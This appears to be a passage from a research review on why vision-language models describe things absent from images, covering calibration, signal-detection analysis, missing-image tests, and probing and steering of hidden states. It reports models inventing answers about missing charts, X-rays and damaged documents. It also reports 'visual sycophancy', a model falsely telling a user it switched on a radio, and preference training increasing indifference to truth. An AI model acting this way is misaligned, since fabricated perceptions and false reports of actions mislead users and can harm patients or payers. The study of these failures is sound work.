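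Under this definition, models can bullshit but don't necessarily do so. Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. It responded with a cheerful account of Major emerging soaked and smiling. A month later, in November 2023, it responded to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher infers that the system had begun to check its claims, though we can't tell from the outputs alone what changed.

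Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, rejects the charge that chatbots produce bullshit, arguing that they lack the ulterior motive of Frankfurt's bullshitter and that their output is related to truth. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" makes the sentence true.

The compass reply works for Shakespeare because word statistics track truths that many texts repeat, but they can't track whether a particular woman is sitting on a bench. Fisher's definition fits the bench case better because it also covers true answers. In the example from earlier sections, the model wrote "bench" without checking and happened to be right, so its answer was neither a lie nor an error. The definition doesn't explain why the model didn't check. The evidence may have been missing, or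 available but unused, so indifference describes the result of these failures and isn't a separate mechanism.

Preference training may make models more indifferent to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared text-only Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, and found that their indifference to truth increased after people had rewarded answers that pleased them.

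### Confidence as measurement and as testimony

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a model gives 90% confidence for each of a hundred answers about pictures, about ninety should be right. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that this standard suits numerical outputs such as softmax probabilities, the numbers a model computes for each possible word. It argues that applying the standard to a sentence like "I'm 95% sure" is a category error, because such a sentence is testimony. As with a witness's report, whether to trust it depends on what the witness perceived and what reasons the witness can give.

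The paper proposes three norms for such a witness. Its confidence should fall when something undermines the grounds for it, such as an object blocking the view. Its confidence should also match the strength of the reasons it gives. Finally, its statements should cohere with what is visible in the picture. An illustrative test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 30 image-classification items, with noise, occlusion, challenges in the text, and pressure without argument. The model gave specific visual reasons, but under mild degradation its stated confidence stayed close to the maximum even as the evidence it cited grew weaker.

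With thirty items and one model, this is only an illustration, and aggregate calibration did catch the overconfidence. "Category error" also seems too strong. A weather forecaster's "70% chance of rain" is testimony, and people can still check how often it rains on such days. But a single calibration score can miss the problem the paper is about. Suppose a model sees 80 clear pictures and 20 blurred ones, and is right about 78 of the clear and 12 of the blurred. If it says "90% sure" every time, its overall calibration is perfect, because it is right 90 times in 100. But it is right about only 60% of the blurred pictures, and its stated confidence gives the user no warning of this.

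The calibration explanation assumes that the model has a better internal signal than the confidence it states. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, reports a gap between stated and internal confidence in two small models, using photographs with realistic damage. For the reasons Herrmann and Levinstein give, this gap is not enough to establish that the models "know" they are wrong. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests one reason why stated confidence is unreliable. Four language models answered a question, stated their confidence, and then decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. Their stated confidence was more closely related to whether they committed than to whether they were right.

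### Sensitivity and criterion: a worked example

A model that says "yes, there is a bench" too often may be bad at telling benches from empty grass, or it may be too ready to say "yes". *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) applies this distinction to hallucination in general. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, quantifies the distinction using sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity is how well the model's evidence distinguishes objects that are present from objects that are absent. The criterion is how much evidence the model requires before saying "yes".

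In the simplest version, each question produces a single number inside the observer, the strength of the evidence that the object is there. The number varies from picture to picture. When the object is present it follows a bell curve centred on d′/2, and when the object is absent it follows a bell curve of the same width centred on −d′/2. The distance d′ between the centres is the sensitivity, in units of the curves' standard deviation. The observer says "yes" whenever the number exceeds a criterion c. As *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes it for a memory task,

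P(yes | present) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P(yes | absent) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A criterion of zero is midway between the curves, and a negative one means a lean towards "yes". Running the formulas backwards gives the estimates in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026). With H for the share of "yes" answers when the object is present, F for the share when it is absent, and z for the inverse of Φ,

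d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Suppose a vision-language model correctly answers 95.2% of questions about present objects and 48.0% of those about absent ones. H is then 0.952, and F is 0.520 because the model wrongly says "yes" to the other 52.0% of questions about absent objects. This gives a z(H) of 1.665 and a z(F) of 0.050, so d′ is about 1.61 and c is about −0.86. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) calls a d′ of 1 moderate and a d′ of 2 strong, so this model distinguishes present from absent objects fairly well. Its main problem is a strong bias towards "yes". Real models can have similarly lopsided scores. In one part of a test in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 answered 95.6% of questions correctly when the answer was "yes" and 31.3% when it was "no".

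If the criterion moves to zero and the model's perception stays the same, the formulas give an accuracy of Φ(0.807), or about 79%, on both kinds of question. False "yes" answers fall from 52% to 21%.

| | d′ | c | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.61 | −0.86 | 95% | 52% |
| Criterion moved to zero | 1.61 | 0 | 79% | 21% |
| Criterion moved further | 1.61 | 1 | 42% | 4% |
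| Better sight | 2.47 | −0.43 | 95% | 21% |

The second and last rows are equally good if we count only invented objects, but they differ in how many real objects the model misses. Moving the criterion to zero raises the share of present objects it misses from 5% to 21%, while improving its sight leaves that share no higher than before. Ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish better sight from a shifted criterion either. On a test with equal numbers of present and absent objects, moving the criterion to zero raises accuracy from about 72% to 79% without improving the model's vision. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), on assessing damaged buildings, describes the opposite case, in which a model can score higher on a benchmark with many unsafe buildings merely by being readier to call buildings unsafe.

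The lean towards "yes" may be reasonable. *FearCaut-Qwen* also reports β, the likelihood ratio at the criterion, equal to exp(½(z(F)² − z(H)²)). The original model's β is about 0.25, so it answers "yes" even on evidence up to four times as likely to come from a picture without the object as from one with it. By Bayes' rule, that is the most accurate policy if four in five questions are about objects that are present. Users may well ask mostly about things they can see in their own pictures. But on a test where only half the objects are present, the same policy makes an unqualified "yes" correct only 65% of the time. The wording is then much firmer than it should be, in line with the calibration explanation.

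A model with an extreme criterion can still have good evidence. In a pilot study, Laubrock asked four commercial models which chat messages an AI had written. Each model labeled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI under every version of the prompt. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings usually ranked AI messages above human ones, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings were worse than chance, with an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34. Laubrock points out that no choice of criterion can produce a below-chance AUROC, because a criterion only moves the dividing line and can't reverse the ranking.

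The calculation has limits when the observer is a vision-language model. If a model says "yes" to every question, H and F are both 1 and z is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts slightly. The formulas also assume the same criterion for every question, but a language prior makes a model more inclined to say "yes" to a dining table than to a giraffe. This bias lowers measured sensitivity when the absent objects are the expected ones, as in the hardest version of POPE. Sensitivity calculated from answers therefore describes the model's whole process from picture to word. Measuring how much the picture's evidence contributes at an earlier stage requires examining the hidden states.

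### What would tell the explanations apart

We can't distinguish between all the explanations from hidden states alone. If a probe can accurately read the correct answer from a model's hidden states on pictures the model gets wrong, that counts against a failure of perception. But we would expect the same result whether the model is lying or just not using the evidence it has.

Changing the incentives helps to distinguish lying from a failure to use visual evidence. If the instructions say that a false "yes" will be penalized ten times as heavily as a false "no", a model that was lying because it gained from a "yes" now has reason to stop, and should get the same pictures right. A model that has the evidence but doesn't use it can say "yes" less often, but it can't do so selectively where "yes" is wrong, because the evidence that distinguishes those cases doesn't affect its answers. A badly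 calibrated model should drop its weakest claims first, so false claims should fall faster than true ones. If the model has no evidence from the picture at all, both should fall at the same rate.

Preference training usually relies on labels for the model's answers, not for what it perceived. Such training can easily shift the model's criterion for reporting something. It can improve perception only if it changes the parts of the model that lose the evidence, which it can't do if the evidence is lost in a frozen image encoder. It should make a lying model honest wherever the people or programs that label the answers can detect a lie, and perhaps nowhere else.

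Training on answers can help most when a model encodes evidence but doesn't use it, because the training can connect the answer to information the model already has. In Laubrock's last experiment, adding 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's training data improved its answers about newspaper and textbook passages, while the probes on the text itself changed little. But its answers about chat messages became inverted, because the model had learned to use a distinction that held for news and was reversed for chats.

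| Explanation | Hidden states on the pictures the model gets wrong | If false "yes" answers become costly | Training on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: the evidence is missing | Probes cannot separate present from absent | Fewer "yes" answers, true and false alike | Moves the criterion; raises sensitivity only if it repairs the stage that loses the evidence |
| Honesty: the model believes one thing and says another | Probes separate them well, and the model uses the state elsewhere as a belief | The model gives the right answer about the same pictures | Honest answers where labels can expose a lie, with no guarantee elsewhere |
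| Calibration: the words are firmer than the evidence | Probes give intermediate scores | The weakest claims go first, with some loss of true ones | Fewer inventions and more omissions, at the same sensitivity |
| Unused evidence | Probes separate them well, but altering the state hardly changes what the model says | Fewer "yes" answers, with little improvement in which ones are right | Sensitivity of the answers can rise while the probes' accuracy stays the same |

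## What models say when the picture is missing, damaged or insufficient

When a model describes a bench that isn't in a photograph, something else in the photograph may have looked like one. Researchers can rule this out by asking about a picture without sending it. The model then hasn't seen anything it describes, even if the description happens to fit the missing picture.

### Questions about pictures that nobody sent

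OpenAI tested its own models on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, after removing all the charts. According to *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), the Chinese edition of the company's launch announcement, the older reasoning model o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the training behind this drop. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to sound certain, because a fallible grader sometimes gives a confident answer a high reward even when the model's reasoning is unsure. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for reporting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks without the necessary network access, and others required a web browser that didn't work. OpenAI also deleted important content from users' requests to imitate questions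 about unavailable images.

This last exercise is very close to the CharXiv test, so the drop is good evidence that training can teach a model to admit that a picture is missing, but weaker evidence that the model has learned anything more general. OpenAI's other results suggest that the training generalizes only partly. When the browsing tool was broken, a situation the training also covered, the rate of deceptive responses fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for GPT-5. The gain was smaller on AbstentionBench, a collection of underspecified, ill-posed and unanswerable questions, where GPT-5 declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3.

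The improvement did not carry over to GPT-5.2. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that this model was more likely than earlier ones to invent answers about missing images, although its overall rate of deception in ordinary use had fallen to 1.6%. Part of the cause was the wording of some prompts, such as "Only output an integer", which gives a model that follows it strictly no way to report that the chart is missing.

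Vision tests of newer models don't necessarily cover this problem. The tests in the vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure whether the model responds safely to disallowed requests that combine text and images, so a good score doesn't show what the model does when a chart is missing.

### Why Phantom-0 found so many more inventions

The models of 2025 did much worse on a second test. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, and called the set Phantom-0. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question as plain text, with no image and no other instructions. On average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time.

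The models' inventions were often very specific. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro answered ninety-eight. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a nonexistent microscope slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. Each listed the microscopic features expected of the tissue it named.

Both tests included GPT-5, but several things could explain why their results are so far apart. The 60% is an average over many models and settings, and GPT-5's own rate may differ. OpenAI's 9% is for GPT-5 with reasoning, whereas Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT models with reasoning switched off. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on requests with missing content. The type of question may matter too. A model can give a plausible answer to "What is the common name of this plant?" without seeing the plant, but a question about one line in one chart has fewer such answers.

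The two groups also scored responses differently. OpenAI counted the responses that a classifier labeled as deceptive. Asadi and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and counted all the others as inventions. Under this rule, refusing to read out a license plate for privacy reasons would count as an invention, but making up a diagnosis and adding "probably" would not. Neither group scored the other's questions by its own method, so it is unclear how much each difference affected the results.

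The wording of the prompt has a large effect on how often models invent answers about missing images. Asadi and colleagues repeated their test with an instruction common in evaluations, which told the model to base its statements "on the visual evidence in the data". Most models then invented an answer 90 to 100% of the time. Writing "Number of attachments: 1" before the question also raised the rates sharply. Both additions imply that there is an image, so the invented answers result from misleading prompts as well as from the models' failure to check for one. The same models reported missing images more often in consumer apps than through the API, possibly because the apps have extra safeguards, but the line about attachments largely removed this advantage.

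Invented findings can do harm when an upload fails without warning. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times per kind, with a prompt that said an image was attached when none was. Overall, diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and they included heart attacks and melanomas. This makes sense if the model is drawing on a language prior. People rarely write about unremarkable moles, so text about moles makes melanomas seem more common than they are.

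### Right answers without the picture

An invented description can also lead to the right answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four frontier models the questions from six benchmarks without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures.

This ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it doesn't subtract the score a model would get by chance. On a yes-or-no test, random guessing gets half the answers right on average, so a model that scores 80% with the pictures would have a ratio of 62.5% even if it guessed at random without them.

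But chance can't explain the results of another of their experiments. They took a language model with three billion parameters and no ability to process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, along with the answers. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The model did all this using patterns in how people and programs had written the questions.

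This repeats the lucky bench example on a large scale, but the text-only model depends little on luck. It has a reliable way to answer correctly without using the X-rays. Anyone who labeled answers true or false would reward it more than they would reward a radiologist who looked at every image.

GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They infer that a model works differently when it behaves as if it had an image. That may be right, but the added instruction also asked the model to answer from its knowledge and give a reason, and these requests alone could have changed the answers.

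As a remedy, Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the picture. On MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, 240 of 1,042 questions survived, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Because the procedure removes questions that a model got right by luck and keeps those whose wording led every model to a wrong answer, the reduced test understates the models' visual ability. It is still useful for comparing them, as the researchers intended.

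### Damaged documents

Users probably send incomplete pictures more often than they forget to send one. A receipt, for example, may be legible except for a smudge over the total. In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied what models write in such cases, using DocHallu, a benchmark of 2,671 pairs of original and damaged document images covering three tasks. All the models they tested reported information from the damaged documents as if the models had perceived it, more often with numbers than with words.

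The difference between numbers and words may come from how much the context narrows the possibilities. Only one English word fits "invo_ce", but an illegible digit in a total could be any of ten. A model that fills both gaps from context will usually be right about the word and wrong about the digit.

If the model writes "invoice", its transcription is correct and most users will be happy with it. But someone checking a document for errors or forgery needs to know which letters are on the page. Under the strong reading of "report only what you perceive", the model should write the word and mark the guessed letter. A grader who compares the transcription with the original document would give no credit for the mark.

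Hwang and colleagues looked for the source of the invented content with activation patching, which replaces hidden states from one run of a model with those from another to see whether the answer changes. The results pointed mainly to errors in the vision encoder, which can grow as the model writes. This gives some support to the perception explanation for damaged documents. Filtering the answers afterwards with a language model reduced users' exposure to invented content by 36% on average and by up to 88%, but it does not change what the vision-language model writes.

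*Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a smaller benchmark of the same type, with 400 test questions about identity cards, receipts and invoices whose text is partly unreadable. If a model invents a digit when reading such a document, a payment can go to the wrong account.

### Videos that don't settle the question

A sharp, undamaged picture also may not contain the answer. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) uses a physics simulator to make 1,404 pairs of test items, each a video with a question. One item in each pair has an answer, and a single change makes the other unanswerable. In 202 pairs, the change is an opaque wall that hides the outcome. In 500 pairs, the video stops before an outcome that nobody could predict, for example while dice are still tumbling. The other 702 pairs keep the video and change only the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour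 that no ball in the video has.

Pramono and colleagues score a model by multiplying two numbers. The first is its accuracy on the answerable items. The second is the share of unanswerable items on which it abstains, minus the share of answerable items on which it abstains, with negative results set to zero:

score = accuracy × max(0, abstention when unanswerable − abstention when answerable)

Suppose a model answers 70% of the answerable items correctly, and abstains on 40% of the unanswerable items and 2% of the answerable ones. Its score is 0.70 × (0.40 − 0.02), or about 0.27. A model that always abstains or never abstains scores zero.

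When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the sixteen models abstained on between 3% and 49% of the unanswerable items. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 0.29. When the prompt told models to write "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, the best score rose to 0.57.

The formulas for sensitivity and criterion in the previous section can give a rough estimate of whether this instruction only made the models more likely to abstain or also improved their choice of when to do so. Here the signal to detect is an unanswerable item, and abstaining counts as "yes". If the instruction changed only the criterion, d′ would stay the same.

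| Model | Abstention without the instruction (unanswerable / answerable) | Abstention with the instruction (unanswerable / answerable) | d′ without | d′ with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% / 1.5% | 83% / 4.2% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% / 0.7% | 64% / 1.7% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% / 1.1% | 39% / 8.9% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% / 2.8% | 76% / 25.6% | 1.7 | 1.4 |

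The two large commercial models abstained more often and more selectively. They could evidently tell many of the unanswerable items from the answerable ones, but didn't act on the difference until prompted to. The two small open models abstained more often but no more selectively, and Gemma then declined to answer a quarter of the questions it could have answered. The d′ values are approximate because the percentages are averages over four quite different sets of items.

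Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, and between 87 and 99% of them described things that the video didn't show. For example, a model asked for the result of a roll might describe the dice coming to rest when the video shows them only tumbling. A guess, such as "the dice will probably show seven", would be easier to defend, because it is a natural reply to the question and the standard prompt didn't say that "I don't know" was acceptable.

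Models abstained about four times as often when the question was flawed as when the visual evidence was missing. Pramono and colleagues take this to mean that models detect flaws in text more easily than gaps in what they see. But the difference depends heavily on the questions. It is largest when the question contains something plainly absurd, such as the weight of a colour, which anyone could spot without the video. In the pairs with a wall, the altered questions are about details that are impossible to observe even in the full video, and most models abstained on them only slightly more often than on the hidden outcomes.

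Reasoning before answering made some models abstain more often, but not others. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, depending on the set of items. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL abstained less often than the ordinary version (29% against 38%), even though about a quarter of its written reasoning on unsupported answers expressed doubt.

GPT-5 had learned to report that a chart was missing, but OpenAI's training doesn't seem to have carried over far beyond that. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 abstained on only 10% of the unanswerable items when the prompt didn't offer that option, and it usually still answered when a wall hid the outcome.

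### Black pictures and "visual sycophancy"

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) tried to find out why a model answers when it has nothing to look at. They asked nine open models the same 1,000 questions, first with the right picture and then with a black rectangle of the same size. They read the answers and also measured how the black rectangle changed the probabilities the models assigned to words.

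Their first measure uses a few fixed sentences such as "The image is completely black." Let S(a | picture) be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to sentence a after seeing a picture and a question. The measure is the largest increase among the sentences when the black rectangle replaces the original:

increase = max over a of [S(a | black) − S(a | original)]

If the increase is above 1.5, which makes each token on average more than about 4.5 times as probable, Hong and Quan conclude that the model has detected the black rectangle. The second measure is how much the model's next-token probabilities differ between the two pictures. They then check whether the model answered or refused, and use the results to sort each model-question pair into one of four groups.

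| Label | Sentences about a black picture become likelier | Word probabilities shift | What the model writes about the black picture | Share of 9,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not considered | Not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | Yes | Little | Not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Clearly | An answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Clearly | A refusal, or that the picture is black | 47.8% |

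In earlier versions of the paper, Hong and Quan reported visual sycophancy at 75.9% and refusal at zero. They counted a model as sycophantic whenever its own response was more probable than the best fixed refusal. But a model's own wording is almost always more probable than a sentence someone else has written, even if both are refusals. Of the 6,828 pairs the rule applied to, it labeled 6,827 as sycophantic, and 4,299 of those were refusals. Qwen3-VL-32B invented an answer for only 1.1% of the black pictures, yet the rule labeled 98.9% of its pairs as sycophantic. Hong and Quan have since corrected the rule and withdrawn the claim that visual sycophancy dominates.

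The label "sycophancy" may not fit the remaining 28.1%. It usually means telling people what they want to hear, and nobody in this experiment pressured the models or hinted at a preferred answer. Hong and Quan acknowledge this, and say they mean only that the model registers the black picture but still gives the kind of answer a user would expect. They suggest "visual akrasia" as an alternative, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgment.

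Both terms imply that the model has a better judgment and acts against it, but the measurements don't establish that it has one. A sentence can become much more likely and still be very unlikely. For a sentence of six tokens, an increase of 1.5 per token in natural log probability multiplies the sentence's probability by about 8,100, which could take it from one in a billion to eight in a million. The model has then responded to the black rectangle, but it may be far from "concluding" that the picture is black. The share of visual sycophancy also depends on the threshold Hong and Quan set for a clear shift in word probabilities, and it ranged from 14.7 to 35.8% as they varied that threshold.

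"Perceptual blindness" is also a doubtful label. Hong and Quan trained linear probes on models' hidden states to distinguish black pictures from real ones. The probes were at least 99% accurate at their best layer in all nine models, including Molmo2-4B, which accounts for most of the pairs labeled blind. Its hidden states differ between a black picture and a photograph, but the difference often doesn't make a sentence about blackness more likely.

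In 28.1% of pairs, the black picture clearly affected the model's probabilities, but the model still answered the question. Some of those answers may be harmless, because a third of the questions ask whether an object is present, and a plain "no" is correct when the picture is black.

The differences between models don't depend on the labels. Pixtral-12B invented answers for 91% of the black pictures, and Qwen3-VL-8B for 4.7%. In two families, the larger model fell into the "sycophancy" group more often than the smaller one (40.1% versus 25.5% in Qwen2.5-VL, and 48.0% versus 34.3% in Llama 3.2 Vision). The share was below 4% in the newer Qwen3-VL models. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the later stages of training made the difference, but they can't separate its effect from those of other changes between generations.

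A model that handles black pictures well may still do badly when the evidence is only partly missing. Qwen3-VL-8B almost always abstained when shown a black rectangle. But in the test by Pramono and colleagues, when it was not invited to abstain, it did so on only 19% of the items with a wall and 9% of those that stopped early. Hong and Quan also showed models unrelated photographs that contained none of the objects in the question. Qwen3-VL-32B reported seeing the objects in 14.3% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so in only 9.7%, although it had invented answers for 40.4% of the black pictures.

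### Stated confidence

A model that answers without enough evidence could at least say it is unsure. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence that vision-language models state with how often they are right, in four kinds of task. The models were often noticeably miscalibrated. Those that work with the image while they reason were consistently better calibrated, and the researchers' two-stage prompt also improved calibration.

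How researchers ask for confidence may affect what models report. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* prompts models for an answer and a confidence score, and its example of the format uses a score of 80%, which could pull the models' own scores towards 80%. The format also leaves little room to report a problem with the picture, as did OpenAI's prompts that allowed only an integer.

Good calibration wouldn't solve the problem of missing pictures either, because the model would also have to tell the user why it is unsure. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA (about 44%) correctly without seeing any of the images. If it had added "44% sure" to every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated. But a user whose upload had failed would take the low number to mean that the image was difficult, and wouldn't learn that it was missing.

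### The same answer from different causes

OpenAI classifies its missing-image test under "deception", which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The launch announcement for GPT-5 gives a clear example from another task, in which a user asked a model to switch on a Wi-Fi radio with a piece of software. The model wrote in its reasoning that the software didn't exist and that it should explain this, but then told the user that the radio was on.

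A model that answers confidently about a missing chart may have registered that the chart was missing and answered anyway, or it may never have registered the absence. The answer can be identical in both cases. The model's written reasoning sometimes settles the matter, as it did with the radio. If the reasoning mentions that the chart is missing, the model must have registered the absence. But if it describes an imaginary chart, the model may still have registered the absence without mentioning it. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with and without an image.

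Hong and Quan tested whether people could tell the difference. Two annotators read 150 pairs of responses, one to the original picture and one to the black rectangle, without knowing the labels. None of the "perceptual blindness" responses the annotators agreed on acknowledged that anything was wrong with the black picture, and 92% answered the question outright. Of the 25 "visual sycophancy" responses they agreed on, 20 gave a direct answer with no sign that the picture was black. By Hong and Quan's measure, the black picture had raised the probability of sentences about blackness in the second group but not in the first, though the annotators could not have learned this from the text.

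## Whether hidden states register an absence before the model answers

Researchers can record a model's hidden states before it starts to answer. These states may show whether the model registered that something was missing, which the answer often doesn't reveal. The conclusions researchers can draw depend on the method they use to read the states and on the examples they used to build that method.

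### Linear probes and the logit lens

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear probes in 2016. A probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state contained only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe's weights were 0.5 and −1, with b = −1. The sum would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the probe would give a probability of about 0.73.

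Researchers train the probe's weights on labeled examples and then test the probe on new ones. They need this test because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred training examples by chance. Even a probe that passes may have learned something that only correlates with the labels, as when a probe meant to detect benches detects parks instead.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. After its last layer, a language model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to give every possible token a score. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer's state. If the scores favour "no" at layer 20, that layer's state already contains the answer in the form the model uses to produce output. If the scores favour no token, the state may still contain the information in a form that later layers convert.

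### Photographs with an essential part missing

*MissingBench-Verified* applies both tools to absence. The benchmark has 452 pairs of photographs. In each pair, one photograph shows an ordinary object and the other is a copy from which the researchers erased a part the object can't work without, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They used a generative image editor for 64% of the copies and a manual eraser for the rest. They then asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

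Nine models released in 2026 correctly answered "not visible" for 40% (MiMo v2.6 Pro) to 70% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the edited photographs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54%. All nine were right about at least 94% of the originals. Three people answered "not visible" for 98% of the edited photographs, but that figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same people's answers to decide which pictures to edit again. Still, all nine models missed 73 of the erased parts, and every model called erased parts "clearly visible" more often than "hard to see".

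A question that names a part may suggest that the part is there, so the researchers asked five of the models to list every part they could see. The models left out 10 to 14% of the parts that were present and 51 to 80% of the parts that had been erased. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives an estimate that the models noticed 40 to 67% of absences, and the models rank in the same order as before. So the wording of the original question is not the main cause of the errors.

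The models still made many errors when the researchers added a simulated report that an object detector had failed to find the part. When the report came before the question, average accuracy rose from 51% to 58%. When it came after the model's first answer, with a request to reconsider, average accuracy reached 66%, but between 44 and 85% of each model's initial errors remained. Because the report was always true, the models may have improved by relying on the detector rather than by checking the picture again.

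### Reading the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B

The researchers couldn't inspect the hidden states of the nine models, which they reached only over the internet, so they ran a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on their own machines. It did worse than any of the nine. After reasoning, it answered "not visible" for only 29% of the edited photographs, although it was right about 97% of the originals.

They trained a linear probe at every layer to distinguish edited photographs from originals. They used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so nothing the model wrote afterward could affect it. They kept all versions of a photograph in either the training set or the test set, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a particular bicycle. For comparison, they also removed the request for reasoning and recorded the probability that the model immediately gave to "not visible".

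The table adds an approximate sensitivity, d′, to the published results. For scores with an AUROC, d′ = √2 · z(AUROC), which assumes that the scores form two bell curves of equal width. For the answer after reasoning, d′ comes from the shares of "visible" answers for originals and for edited copies.

| Readout | Layers | AUROC | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
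| Linear probe | 2–36 | 0.89–0.94 | 1.7–2.2 |
| Logit lens | 1–32 | 0.29–0.64 | No steady signal |
| Logit lens | 33–36 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.5–1.0 |
| Immediate answer | Output | 0.82 | 1.3 |
| Answer after reasoning | Output | Not available | 1.4 |

At layer 0 the probe performs at chance because the last token of the prompt is always the same and has not yet received information from the picture. From layer 1 onwards, the probe separates the photographs better than the model's answers do. The logit lens finds little until the last four layers, so what the probe detects before then is not yet in the form of an answer.

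The 29% makes the loss between hidden state and answer look larger than it is. It is the share of edited photographs for which the model answered "not visible", and unlike AUROC, it depends on the model's criterion. The model separates the two sets about as well after reasoning as before, according to the estimates in the last column. It scores only 29% mainly because it is strongly biased towards calling parts visible (its criterion c is about −1.2). The difference left to explain is between a d′ of about 1.3 for the answers and about 2 for the probe.

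### Steering towards "not visible"

To steer the model, the researchers then subtracted the average hidden state for originals from the average for edited photographs, and added the resulting direction at layer 27 while the model worked on 179 new pairs. The values in the last two columns again come from applying the signal-detection formulas to the published percentages.

| Steering strength | "Not visible" for edited photographs | "Not visible" for originals | Average accuracy | d′ | c |
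|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 2.8% | 62.6% | 1.3 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 45.8% | 7.8% | 69.0% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 8 | 65.2% | 21.8% | 71.7% | 1.2 | −0.2 |

At the highest steering strength, the model noticed more than twice as many missing parts, but it also reported a visible part as missing in more than one in five original pictures. Sensitivity dropped slightly, though with 179 pairs the drop could be noise. Steering seems to have moved only the criterion, which is unsurprising because the researchers added the same direction for every picture. With its original sensitivity and a criterion of zero, the model would have averaged about 75% accuracy, higher than it achieved with steering. The gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that steering added information that the answers had lacked.

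Changing the prompt had almost the same effect. When the researchers told the model "You are a careful visual inspector" and asked it to think step by step, it answered "not visible" for 45.6% of the edited photographs and 7.5% of the originals.

They also tried steering along the probe's direction, which separated new pairs with an AUROC of 0.90. At layer 27, this barely changed the reasoned answers. The model may therefore not rely on the feature that best distinguishes the photographs when it answers.

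### Missing parts or traces of editing

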